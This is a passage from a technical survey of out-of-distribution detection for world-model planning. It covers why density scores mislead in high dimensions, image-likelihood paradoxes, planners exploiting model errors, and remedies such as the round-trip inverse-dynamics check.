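The coupling flow was the best detector on Hopper, but the diffusion model gave higher returns with both base methods despite being a poor detector. Tumay and colleagues suggest that the general pessimism of the diffusion model's saturated tanh penalty helped. They did not run a constant penalty, which would test that explanation directly.

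The differences could also be due to chance. With MBPO, the two scores are 14 and 10, both close to complete failure, with spreads of about 9. With MOBILE, the difference could come from one failed run.

The noise test may also have measured the wrong ability. On Hopper, policy training can fail because the dynamics model wrongly predicts whether the robot falls. A detector that recognises shifted recordings perfectly can still miss this error, because both standing and falling appear in the data.

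Tumay and colleagues conclude that better detection generally gives better policies, with Hopper as the exception. The best detector gave the best policy on three of the four datasets. If each of the five estimators were equally likely to give the best policy, three or more matches would occur only about 3% of the time. But on the heart-pump data, the best detector's policy was best on reward and not on weaning, and on Walker2d the best policy led by only one or two points, less than the spread between runs. The errors that matter are those the dynamics model makes on its own rollouts, and measuring each score's correlation with them would show whether the better detectors were better at finding them.

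## Why density scores mislead in high dimensions

Even an exact density can be a bad guide to coverage. In a standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions, a sample's squared length is the sum of 1,000 squared standard normal variables, so it averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. The log-density is minus half the squared length, plus a constant. The origin therefore has a log-density about 500 nats higher than a typical sample's, although samples almost never fall near it. Halving every coordinate of a sample cuts its squared length to about 250 and raises its log-density by about 375 nats. A density-based OOD score would rate the shrunken point as far better covered than the real sample.

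Density scores mislead in high dimensions because they ignore volume. The probability of landing in a region is roughly its density times its volume. Almost all samples from a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions lie in a thin shell about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$ from the origin. At half that distance, the density is higher by a factor of $e^{375}$, but the corresponding volume is smaller by a factor of $2^{1000}$, or about $e^{693}$, so samples there are rarer by a factor of about $e^{318}$.

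Information theory calls such a shell the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, define it for a single input by

$$\big|-\log p(x) - H\big| \le \epsilon,$$

where $H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over samples. A typical input has an energy close to the average, not the lowest possible energy.

A planner that subtracts energy from reward can raise its score by choosing atypical states. With the penalty weight of 2 from the earlier example, shrinking one imagined state by half would add 750 points. A threshold removes this incentive because density above the threshold adds nothing to the score, but the shrunken state still passes.

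Distance to the nearest recording has the same flaw. Given a million recordings from this Gaussian, a new sample is about 40 units from the nearest one, while the origin is only about 28 units from the nearest one. A nearest-neighbour score would therefore rate the origin, which has no recordings near it, as more familiar than real data.

### House numbers that outscore photographs

The problem became widely known in 2018, when two groups independently found it in image models. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and computed its density on SVHN, which contains images of house numbers. They report bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p$ divided by the 3,072 values in an image, so a lower score means a higher density.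 Held-out CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 and SVHN images averaged 2.39. Over a whole image, that gap makes the log-density of SVHN images about 2,300 nats higher on average.

A flow trained on pictures of clothes likewise gave handwritten digits a higher density than clothes, and a VAE and a PixelCNN behaved the same way. The effect did not occur in reverse, as a flow trained on house numbers gave photographs a lower density than house numbers. Images of a single colour had the highest density of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension. Yet samples from the model trained on photographs never look like house numbers.

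Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, reported the same result for photographs and house numbers. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, found an AUROC of 0.063 for a flow on these datasets and 0.064 for a diffusion model. This means that if one photograph and one house number are picked at random, both models give the house number the higher likelihood about 94% of the time. Reversing the sign of the OOD score would fix this case, but detection would then fail for models trained on house numbers and tested on photographs, where the flow's unreversed score has an AUROC of 0.987.

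### Why simple images score well

Low contrast explains part of it. Suppose the model is a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $n$ dimensions, and other data have the same mean but a smaller variance $\tau^2$. Their average log-density is then higher by

$$\frac{n}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Under a Gaussian fitted to 1,000-dimensional training data, inputs with the same mean but 10% less variance in every dimension have an average log-density 50 nats higher than the training data. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as the training photographs but 11 to 21% less variance, depending on the colour channel. Nalisnick and colleagues used a second-order approximation to extend the argument to a restricted type of flow, and it predicts that house numbers will get higher densities than the photographs whatever the network's weights. They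 also confirmed that fading images towards grey raises their density. But the approximation is crude, and it does not explain why a flexible network did not learn what the photographs depict.

One explanation is that flows mostly learn local pixel statistics. Kirichenko and colleagues and Schirrmeister and colleagues, both cited by Kamkari and colleagues, found that the usual convolutional flows concentrate on fine local detail and correlations between neighbouring pixels. Each pixel in a smooth image is easy to predict from its neighbours, whatever the image shows. The complexity explanation is much the same, since smooth images also compress to fewer bits.

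Kamkari and colleagues explain how a region can have high density even though a model almost never samples from it. A three-dimensional model might put 99.9% of its probability on a flat sheet and 0.1% on a distant needle. The sheet extends about 1 unit in two directions and the needle in one, and each is 0.0001 units thick in its remaining directions. The peak density is ten times higher on the needle, although only one sample in a thousand comes from there. If house numbers vary in fewer directions than photographs, a model can assign them a high density while giving them almost no total probability. This would also explain why the paradox appears only when the unfamiliar images are the simpler ones.

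Estimation error is the remaining possible explanation. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) argues that a density network is as unreliable far from its training data as any other network, because many different networks fit the same data. If random differences between networks were the main cause, averaging several should help, but the gap barely changed when Nalisnick and colleagues averaged five Glow models. Kamkari and colleagues found that some models gave their own samples a lower density than out-of-distribution images, so a poor match between the samples and the data cannot fully explain the problem.

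These explanations are compatible. Maximum likelihood training barely penalises a wrong density in a region with almost no probability, low dimension makes such regions possible, and local pixel statistics determine which images fall into them. Typicality is a less complete explanation. A Glow model trained on faces gave CIFAR-10 photographs nearly the same distribution of log-densities as faces, so the photographs looked typical.

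### Coordinates can reverse the ranking

Better estimation would not solve this problem, because density depends on which variables represent the data. Suppose a robot's recorded speeds lie between 0 and 1 m/s with density $2x$, which makes 0.9 m/s nine times as dense as 0.1 m/s. If we record $x^3$ instead, which is proportional to the power needed to overcome air resistance, the density at speed $x$ becomes $2/(3x)$, and 0.1 m/s is nine times as dense as 0.9 m/s. Recording $x^2$ would make every speed equally dense.

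Density depends on the choice of coordinates because of the same stretching factor that appears in a normalizing flow's log-density. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) prove in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that a change of coordinates can produce practically any ranking of the inputs, and that changing a single coordinate is enough. Typicality tests also fail, because in some coordinates the density is uniform and every point passes. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives an example where the new coordinates place the anomalies where ordinary data are dense, so a search for low density misses them.

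Le Lan and Dinh point out that image formats and camera sensors were developed for purposes other than detecting anomalies, so there is no reason to expect density in pixel space to match anyone's idea of an anomaly. They accept that nobody chooses coordinates to make a detector fail. Their argument against density scores is weaker for a robot with a handful of physical measurements, because the Lipschitz bound connects density to model error in any coordinates where the error changes slowly, and standardised positions and velocities are often a reasonable choice.

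Learned features offer less protection because a network can stretch a direction in feature space and compensate in the next layer, which changes the density but not the predictions. Forcing the features to follow a standard Gaussian doesn't prevent this. Le Lan and Dinh prove that in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

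A ratio of two densities avoids the problem because the stretching factor cancels. But someone has to choose the second density, which amounts to guessing where the anomalies will be. Contrastive training already involves such a choice, because the negative examples determine what counts as unfamiliar.

### Testing the remedies on images

Kamkari and colleagues compared several remedies. One is a likelihood ratio based on the work of Ren and colleagues, who train a second density model on distorted data and compare the two log-densities. This comparison should cancel the advantage of smooth images. Another is a complexity correction based on the work of Serrà and colleagues, who estimate that advantage with an image compressor. The table gives AUROCs, and each column heading names the training images first and the unfamiliar images second.

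| OOD score | Clothes, digits | Photographs, house numbers | Photographs, faces | House numbers, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, density | 0.073 | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 |
| Flow, size of score gradient | 0.516 | 0.722 | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Flow, likelihood ratio | 0.666 | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.302 |
| Flow, complexity correction | 0.939 | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 |
| Flow, density and local dimension | 0.951 | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 |
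| Diffusion, density | 0.240 | 0.064 | 0.360 | 0.996 |
| Diffusion, reconstruction error | 0.970 | 0.876 | 0.630 | 0.984 |
| Diffusion, density and local dimension | 0.912 | 0.944 | 0.648 | 0.996 |
| Normalized autoencoder | 0.995 | 0.919 | 0.887 | 0.948 |

The likelihood ratio did badly, though competitors reran it and may not have gotten its best performance. Both it and the complexity correction lost accuracy on the last pair, where plain density works. A correction designed for one direction of the paradox can therefore reduce accuracy in the other, and the direction a planner will face is unknown in advance.

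Kamkari and colleagues' method flags an input if its density is low, or if its density is high but the model's density around it extends in unusually few directions. For a flow, they estimate this local dimension by counting the directions in which the network does not shrink its input almost to zero. The method fixes most of the failures, but its AUROC figures somewhat overstate its performance. They use the best pair of thresholds for each false-alarm rate, and finding that pair requires examples of the unfamiliar images.

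It is also too slow for most planners. The diffusion version evaluates the network on noisy copies of each input, and it uses more copies than the input has dimensions. A typical CEM plan makes 45,000 queries, so with 3,072-dimensional images each decision takes over 138 million evaluations.

The normalized autoencoder, an energy-based model designed for OOD detection, had an AUROC of at least 0.88 on all eight pairs tested. This is encouraging for energy scores, but *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) found that some energy-based models rank outliers correctly even though the densities they assign to them can be inaccurate. Such a model may be good enough for a threshold, which needs only a correct ranking, but not for a penalty that depends on the score's value.

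Typicality tests work best on batches. Nalisnick and colleagues average the negative log-density over a batch and flag the batch if the average is too far from the training average in either direction. With Glow trained on photographs and a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and all batches of ten. It flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, which resembles the training set but has more categories, even with 150 images per batch.

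A planner could treat the states of a rollout as a batch, but those states are not independent, and a single impossible step can be lost in the average. The test also doesn't account for a point's direction from the mean. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, a point with one coordinate at 31.6 and all others at zero has the typical energy, even though that coordinate is more than 31 standard deviations from its mean.

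Choi and colleagues proposed to remedy this with the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC), which averages the log-density over an ensemble of five models and subtracts its variance across them. WAIC separated house numbers from photographs. This surprised the researchers, because in a Gaussian test it had scored the origin highest, just as plain density does. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the reported performance, so WAIC is a weak basis for a planner.

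### Features that discard the difference

Computing density over learned features instead of pixels should reduce the influence of smoothness and contrast, but it helps only if the features retain whatever makes an input unfamiliar. Choi and colleagues imagine a classifier that solves its task using only the first pixel. Any image with a normal first pixel would then have normal features, even if the rest of the image were unfamiliar.

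Less extreme cases occur in practice. Li, Lu and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs (*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, 2025). Its features for cats and dogs largely overlapped, since nothing in training required it to separate them, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

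To find out how much information the features had lost, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. They treat its performance as an estimate of the best any feature-based method could do, because an ordinary detector isn't trained on unfamiliar images. Even with the largest DINOv2 network, the classifier's AUROC was more than five points below perfect on a hard set of new object categories. DINOv2 also supplies the features for DINO-WM, the world model that Jing and Boularias modified by adding a reconstruction penalty.

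Features can also contain useful information mixed with too much irrelevant information. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions in feature space, detection with Mahalanobis distance improved by more than ten points on average. But the useful directions differed between sets of unfamiliar images, and directions chosen for one set made detection worse on others. A designer therefore cannot know which directions to keep without examples of the unfamiliar inputs the detector will face.

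### The wrong question, and the planner's question

Li and colleagues argue that the common detectors fail because they don't measure whether an input is out of distribution. A classifier's uncertainty measures doubt about which known label applies. Distance between features measures whether the network's internal response is unusual. Density measures how concentrated the training data are at $x$, but deciding whether $x$ came from a different distribution requires the ratio $p(x\mid\text{OOD})/p(x)$.

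In their simplest example, familiar data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar data from a Gaussian with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The correct density of the familiar data assigns the same value to 2 and −2 and gives an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model, a Gaussian centred far to the left, gives 0.921 because it ranks inputs by how far right they lie.

Fit and detection also conflicted in image features. After a mixture of Gaussians was fitted to a standard classifier's features, replacing the estimated covariances with generic ones worsened the fit but steadily improved detection. Among RealNVP flows of different sizes, those that fit images of faces better were not consistently better at detecting other photographs. Likelihood on held-out recordings is therefore a poor basis for choosing a planner's OOD score.

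They also criticize ensembles. With unlimited familiar data, epistemic uncertainty about the network's weights disappears, but unfamiliar inputs still exist. In their test with a Bayesian classifier, detection got worse as training data increased.

For planning, this objection applies only where the models' predictions agree but are wrong, as in Suh and colleagues' pit example, because low disagreement is the right score when the predictions are correct.

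Training on examples of the unfamiliar class doesn't avoid the problem either. Li and colleagues found that an extra "none of these" category worked only for test images similar to the examples. Training a classifier to be uncertain on outliers reduced its accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images. A planner could similarly perform worse if training made its OOD score reject states that the dynamics model predicts accurately.

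### From images to planning states

How much this applies to a planner depends on what the planner scores. For any $n$-dimensional Gaussian, the log-density at the mean is $n/2$ nats higher than the average log-density of samples, and the samples' log-densities have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n/2}$.

| Numbers in the input | Advantage of the mean | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 nats | 2.2 |
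| 23 (a transition in GORMPO's running robot) | 11.5 nats | 3.4 |
| 100 | 50 nats | 7.1 |
| 3,072 (a small colour image) | 1,536 nats | 39 |

Typicality hardly matters when a state is described by ten numbers, but with a hundred, a plan can gain a lot of density by moving towards an average state that never occurs. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders* similarly suggests that density may work for simple estimators such as KDE on low-dimensional data, but not in general for deep networks on high-dimensional data.

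Low intrinsic dimension can make density scores misleading even when the state has only a few dimensions. Suppose a robot's state includes nine joint velocities, which have a standard deviation of 1 while it moves and 0.01, from sensor noise, while it stands still. If it stands still in 1% of the recordings and its other measurements are equally spread out in both cases, standing still has a log-density about $9\ln 100 - \ln 99 \approx 37$ nats higher than moving. This density is correct, and the recordings cover standing still well, but a penalty proportional to energy would give the robot a much larger incentive to stop than safety requires. GORMPO's penalty avoids this because it is zero everywhere above its threshold.

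Density scores mislead most when the states are pixels. A world model trained on squared error tends to average over the possible next frames, and averaging two equally likely, independent images halves their variance. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, that alone would raise the log-density by 250 nats. The density score could therefore rise as the predictions blur, when a planner needs it to fall.

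Suh and colleagues learn the score gradient directly, but this does not solve the typicality problem. For the Gaussian, the exact score gradient points straight to the origin from everywhere. Less smoothing helps because the peaks of the smoothed density then lie at recorded data points.

### Latent models that ignore the action

A latent world model's dynamics can discard a change, just as its features can. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, trained a world model on images of a simulated car avoiding an obstacle. The recordings contained no collisions, so near the obstacle they included only the few steering commands that were safe there. The model learned to predict that steering made little difference there. For a command that would cause a crash, it predicted features much like those of a safe drive, so an OOD score based on that prediction did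 not flag the command.

They derive a condition for this failure. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between a new action and a recorded one. Suppose the true next features move by at least $m\Delta$ and the predicted ones by at most $L\Delta$, with $L < m$. If the prediction error at the recorded action is $\epsilon_0$, the error at the new action is at least

$$(m-L)\,\Delta - \epsilon_0.$$

If the OOD score changes by at most $K$ per unit of feature distance, then an action at distance $\Delta$ from the recorded action raises the score by at most $KL\Delta$. With $m=1$, $L=0.2$, $K=1$ and $\epsilon_0=0.05$, an action at distance 1.5 has an error of at least 1.15 but raises the score by at most 0.3. A threshold set 0.3 above the recorded action's score would not reject this action.

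Their remedy adds a term to the world model's training loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(g - \left\lVert \frac{\partial \hat f(z,a)}{\partial a}\right\rVert_F^2,\; 0\right)\right].$$

The norm adds up the squared derivatives of all predicted features with respect to the action, and the term penalises the model when this sum falls below a target $g$. The penalty applies only to well-covered transitions, because making the model more sensitive to the action where data are sparse could amplify errors.

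In two of the tests, a filter checked the commands of a random controller. The table gives the share of runs without a collision.

| Task and OOD score | Ordinary model | With sensitivity term |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car, nearest neighbours | 60% | 80% |
| Simulated car, flow | 91% | 96% |
| Simulated car, ensemble | 38% | 44% |
| Real robot, nearest neighbours | 24% | 38% |
| Real robot, flow | 90% | 100% |
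| Real robot, ensemble | 15% | 75% |

With 200 trials per method, the gain for nearest neighbours in simulation is well beyond chance. The flow's gain on the real robot is only five runs out of 50. The ensemble's percentages on the real robot cannot come from 50 trials, since 15% of 50 is 7.5, so that comparison is harder to judge.

In a block-pulling task, a filter built on the ordinary model cut failures from 24% to 20%, and one built on the sensitive model cut them to 15%. When the policy also trained inside the world model, the sensitivity term reduced failures from 12% to 5%, though unfinished runs rose from 1% to 5%.

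The flow did better than the ensemble in these filters, the opposite of what Seo and colleagues found in their car task. Yu and colleagues think the ensemble did worse because its networks share the same insensitivity and so make the same wrong prediction. Which OOD score works better evidently depends on the world model.

The sensitivity term makes the model respond to actions, but not necessarily correctly. The norm can reach its target when the model responds strongly to one motor and not at all to another. Scoring the action together with the latent state is a simpler safeguard, because an unusual action can then raise the score even if it doesn't affect the prediction. Joint scoring helped the density filter in Seo and colleagues' car task.

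## Plans that fool both the world model and the OOD score

Most OOD scores for latent world models use only the predicted states. They can flag a prediction that looks unlike anything in the recordings, but a wrong prediction may look ordinary. Planning makes this likely, because the search favours predicted states that match the goal, and the goal is usually a familiar scene. If the model wrongly predicts that a plan reaches the goal, the last predicted state will lie close to real data.

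### Errors that lower the predicted cost

You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, work out which errors harm a planner. Let $\hat D(u)$ be the predicted final distance to the goal under plan $u$, and $D(u)$ the true distance. The planner picks the plan $\hat u$ with the lowest predicted distance, although $u^*$ is truly the best. Since $\hat D(\hat u) \le \hat D(u^*)$,

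$$D(\hat u) - D(u^*) \;\le\; \big[\hat D(u^*) - D(u^*)\big] + \big[D(\hat u) - \hat D(\hat u)\big].$$

The loss can be large only if the model overestimates the distance for the best plan or underestimates it for the chosen one. Suppose the best plan would end 0.10 from the goal and the model predicts 0.15. Another plan would end 2.0 away, but the model predicts 0.05. The planner picks the second plan and ends up 1.9 farther from the goal than necessary. You et al. call such underestimates "holes". Overestimates for other bad plans do no harm.

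A model's average error on recorded data is a poor guide to the regions where it predicts badly. On a block-pushing task, You and colleagues trained three models that differed only in their random seed. Their validation losses were similar, ranging from 0.0089 to 0.0103, but planning succeeded 78%, 84% and 92% of the time.

They recommend filling the holes with a penalty that grows with a predicted state's distance from the data, but they did not test this. The penalty works only if the predicted state is actually away from the data.

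### Longer searches, worse plans

Tian and colleagues measured how often a search ends in a hole. CEM normally returns only the plan from its last round, but they executed the plan from every round, each time from the same starting state.

On the Wall task, a simulated agent has to go through a door to reach a goal in another room. With the released DINO-WM model, the success rate over 148 problems peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds, fell to 0.39 after the usual 30, and reached 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, but the true cost, computed the same way from the frame the simulator reached, rose after round 11.

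The search found a working plan for 122 of the 148 problems at some point in its 30 rounds, but the final plan failed on 64 of those 122. Tian and colleagues call this share (52%) the planner's adversarial rate, after adversarial examples, which are images optimised until a classifier confidently mislabels them.

Luck would not make the overall success rate fall by 17 points while the predicted cost improves, though some of these losses could be luck. With 30 attempts per problem, a borderline plan may succeed once and then fail after a trivial change.

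The table gives the results for thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. JEPA-WM is another released latent world model. The MPPI planner samples action sequences as CEM does, but averages them, giving more weight to those with low predicted cost. The last column shows success with a repair that Tian and colleagues call the round-trip check.

| Planner | Task | World model | Adversarial rate | Success | Success with check |
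|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI | Wall | DINO-WM | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| CEM | Wall | DINO-WM | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| CEM | Reacher | LeWorldModel | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| MPPI | Wall | JEPA-WM | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| MPPI | Cube | LeWorldModel | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| CEM | Cube | LeWorldModel | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| CEM | Wall | JEPA-WM | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| CEM | PushT | LeWorldModel | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
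| CEM | TwoRoom | LeWorldModel | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| MPPI | TwoRoom | LeWorldModel | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| CEM | PushT | JEPA-WM | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| CEM | PushT | DINO-WM | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| CEM | PointMaze | DINO-WM | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Seven of the thirteen lose at least 14% of the problems they had solved. The losses occur with both planners and all three world models, but four of the seven cases are on Wall.

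A lower validation loss did not prevent adversarial plans. Tian and colleagues recomputed some normalisation statistics in the TwoRoom model, which cut its validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012, but CEM's adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%.

### Scores that could not tell the plans apart

Tian and colleagues took the problems that CEM had solved in at least one round and tested whether any score separated the later plans that failed from those that still worked. The table gives the AUROCs.

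| Score | Computed from | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | prediction | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance to nearest training state | prediction | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other OOD scores | prediction | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest action | actions | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | actions | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The other OOD scores, including Mahalanobis distance and the VAE score of Jing and Boularias, miss the failing plans because those plans end in realistic predictions. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had a last predicted state as close to the training data as a real frame is. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, 95% of them did.

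The action scores did a little better on Wall because the failing plans there contain oversized actions. Clipping every action to the training range raised success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.52, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.61 on Cube and from 0.77 to 0.70 on TwoRoom. On Cube, only 3% of the actions were outside the range before clipping, and the failing plans combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicts.

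These results do not rule out every OOD score. Each score in the table uses either the prediction or the actions, so the test did not cover a density over full transitions. The test also used plans that the search had already chosen. A penalty acts during the search and has to rank only the candidates for one problem, so a poor detector could still be a useful penalty. Tian and colleagues tried one uncertainty penalty inside the search, the disagreement among five predictors, and it raised success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.61. They did not try a density penalty.

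### The mislabelled data behind the Wall failures

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to an error in the released training data. For each unit of action, the agent moves two units in the images but one in the stored positions. DINO-WM learned both rates, so it predicts half the true change in position. CEM exploits this error by choosing actions that are too large.

Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised success from 0.39 to 0.82 and cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. The extra training alone does not explain the gain, because on 50 problems the same fine-tuning with the original labels reached a success rate of only 0.42, compared with 0.84 with corrected labels.

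This is a real case of the backwards steering sensor. The model is wrong despite plentiful data, so a measure of coverage detects nothing until the actions become unusually large. Wall is therefore an unfavourable test for OOD scores, and its 52% adversarial rate is a poor guide to results on clean data. Cube is a better guide, since nobody has reported a labelling error there. CEM's adversarial rate on Cube is 16%, and the OOD scores did little better there than on Wall.

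### Reading the actions back

A planner can check whether its planned actions match the predicted transitions without running the plan. *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) uses an inverse dynamics model to infer the action behind each predicted transition, and adds the mismatch with the planned action to the plan's cost. The paper reports better planning across four world models and six tasks.

DINO-WM and LeWorldModel complicate this because they predict only one state for every five actions. Suppose five moves of 3, −1, 2, 0 and 1 cm take the agent 5 cm forward, just as five moves of 1 cm would. A network given only the start and end states can do no better than predict 1 cm for each move, which gives a mean squared error of 2 even though the plan and the predicted state agree. On TwoRoom, a network trained to recover single actions did no better than predicting their average.

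Tian and colleagues therefore compare only the sum of each block. With $g$ as the inverse dynamics model, $\hat z_t$ as the predicted states, $s(a_t)$ as the summed actions of block $t$ and $H$ as the number of blocks, the mismatch is

$$r = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big\lVert g(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t)\big\rVert^2,$$

and the planner minimises

$$\hat c + \beta\,\frac{\operatorname{std}(\hat c)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}\, r ,$$

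where $\hat c$ is the predicted cost. The standard deviations run over the candidates in the current round, so $\beta$ has a similar meaning on every task. The network trains in minutes and adds between 0.2% and 3.1% to planning time.

On Wall, this check raised success from 0.39 to 0.76. Stopping CEM at its best round gave 0.56, the ensemble penalty gave 0.61, and the check on single actions gave 0.64. The model with corrected labels reached 0.82, and this check came close to that without using those labels.

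To see why the check helps, Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from a single round and compared their predicted and true costs. At round 10 of an ordinary search on Wall, 85% of a difference in predicted cost carried over to the true cost. By round 20 only 44% did, so CEM was selecting mostly for model error. With the check, 80% still carried over at round 20.

Replanning hides much of the problem on Wall. The released protocol stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse, and then allows replanning. With a second plan, CEM succeeds at a rate of 0.88 alone and 0.89 with the check. On Cube, the check still helps when replanning is allowed, raising success from 0.70 to 0.81.

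### Where the round-trip check falls short

Success fell in five of the thirteen settings, all with adversarial rates of 8% or less. The largest drop, from 0.67 to 0.52 on block pushing with JEPA-WM, was as large as the gain on Cube. Tian and colleagues advise leaving planners with such low rates unchanged. They could not have reached that conclusion from tuning alone, because the smallest weight they tried was 0.25, not zero.

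The check also assumes that the actions in a block can be summed. This assumption suits an agent that moves by a commanded distance better than it suits Reacher, where the actions are joint torques and success rose only from 0.37 to 0.41.

A longer search can make the check less effective. When CEM ran for 60 rounds on Wall instead of 30, success with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65. CEM may have started to exploit errors in the inverse dynamics model as well, though success on Cube did not fall.

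A more basic limit is that the check compares the plan with the model's prediction, not with the world. If the delivery robot's model predicts that a command to drive 1 m forward will take it 1 m forward through the kitchen counter, the action read back from that prediction matches the command exactly, and the plan passes the check.

Several recent methods use the same comparison in other ways. World action models generate an action sequence and an imagined future together, and Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) found that agreement between the two separates successful from failed rollouts on many tasks. *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) uses that agreement to help rank candidates. *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning* (2026) uses an inverse dynamics model to propose CEM's initial actions.

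*FICReg* applies the comparison during training, using a frozen inverse dynamics model to test the predictor's transitions. This does not seem to help planning much. *VIScore* (Wu, Balestriero and Levine, 2026) lists *FICReg*'s published success rates on four tasks as 94%, 81%, 72% and 87%, compared with 96%, 86%, 74% and 87% for LeWorldModel without it.

### Testing for holes without running the plans

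Tian and colleagues suggest running their test on about 50 problems first. With one execution after each of 30 rounds per problem, that is 1,500 executions, which is easy in a simulator but impractical on most robots. Executing the plan only after rounds 5, 10, 20 and 30 would cut this to 200.

Wu and colleagues offer a test that needs only recordings. They set the state that a recorded action sequence reached as the goal, then run a small search inside the world model for a different sequence with a lower predicted cost. Because the recorded sequence reached the goal exactly, no other sequence can do better, and any apparent improvement comes from model error. Their "sobriety" measure is the share of 64 such cases in which the search finds no improvement.

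An apparent improvement over the recorded actions can be harmless, because a different action sequence may reach the same place. The result also depends on the size of the search, since a long enough search will find a sequence that beats the recorded actions in almost any imperfect model. Sobriety is therefore most useful for comparing models under the same search.

Wu and colleagues combine it with a measure of rollout accuracy and a measure of how much the actions affect the predictions. On held-out model checkpoints from three tasks, the product had a rank correlation of 0.91 with planning success. On Cube, the product did not track success. They attribute this to the gripper either catching the cube or missing it.

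### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

A rollout can return to familiar states even when no planner steers it there. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the recurrent state-space model, which combines a memory carried from step to step with a random latent state. The Dreamer agents use this model to train policies on imagined rollouts.

They trained it on images from four simulated control tasks, five times per task, along with an ensemble of five networks to measure disagreement. For each trained model, they chose ten starting states with very low disagreement and ten with very high, then used the model to predict 50 steps from each. An added decoder turned the latent states into body positions. Running the same actions in the simulator gave the true positions.

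From the familiar starts, the position error grew while disagreement stayed low. From the unfamiliar starts, disagreement began high but quickly fell to the level seen from familiar starts, although the positions were still wrong. In a two-dimensional projection, these rollouts moved towards the regions where most of the model's transitions occur. By contrast, when a rollout started to go wrong in an ensemble that predicted low-dimensional robot states, the predictions became unstable and disagreement stayed high.

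Some of the fall in disagreement would have happened anyway, because Berger and colleagues picked the unfamiliar starts for their unusually high disagreement. That selection cannot explain the fall from familiar starts. Berger and colleagues also describe the two-dimensional plots as observations rather than definitive findings. The two kinds of model used different versions of the running robot.

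The drift matters for control because the familiar regions seem to be high-reward. In imagined rollouts, the model systematically predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator, but its reward predictions were accurate when it received a real observation at every step.

### Whether density scores share the fault

Berger and colleagues did not test density scores, but a density over latent states should have the same problem, possibly in a worse form. Disagreement is low in familiar regions as a side effect of training, whereas density is high there by definition. The density score therefore improves as the rollout drifts back toward those regions, regardless of the true state.

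A density over full transitions can catch the error only at the jump from an unfamiliar state to a familiar one. That jump is itself unusual, so it should have high energy, but every later step looks normal. Suppose the jump has energy 12 and the other 19 steps of a rollout have energy 1. The average is 1.55, compared with 1.0 for an ordinary rollout, while the maximum is 12. A planner should therefore score the rollout by its highest-energy step or cut it off at the jump. UNISafe applies a threshold to each step, which catches the jump if disagreement is still high when it occurs.

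No rule for combining per-step scores helps with the rollouts that start from familiar states, because small errors accumulate there without any unusual step. Berger and colleagues suspect that the errors come from how these latent models learn their dynamics, and that better uncertainty estimates alone will not fix the problem.

### MEND: scoring and correcting predictions

Alrasheed and colleagues report more encouraging results for a score on predicted latent states. Their method, MEND, trains a denoising network on pairs of successive real states to learn the score gradient of the possible next states given the current one. MEND uses the squared length of this gradient at the predicted state as its OOD score.

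The reachability detector described earlier can flag a familiar scene that cannot follow from the current one. Its AUROC is 0.80 on Wall and 0.69 in the maze, compared with 0.65 and 0.63 for a single Gaussian fitted to valid states.

DINO-WM divides each image into 196 patches, so the gradient also shows which patches look wrong. This is useful because the errors are concentrated. Late in long rollouts, the 20% of patches that looked most wrong contained over 80% of the total error.

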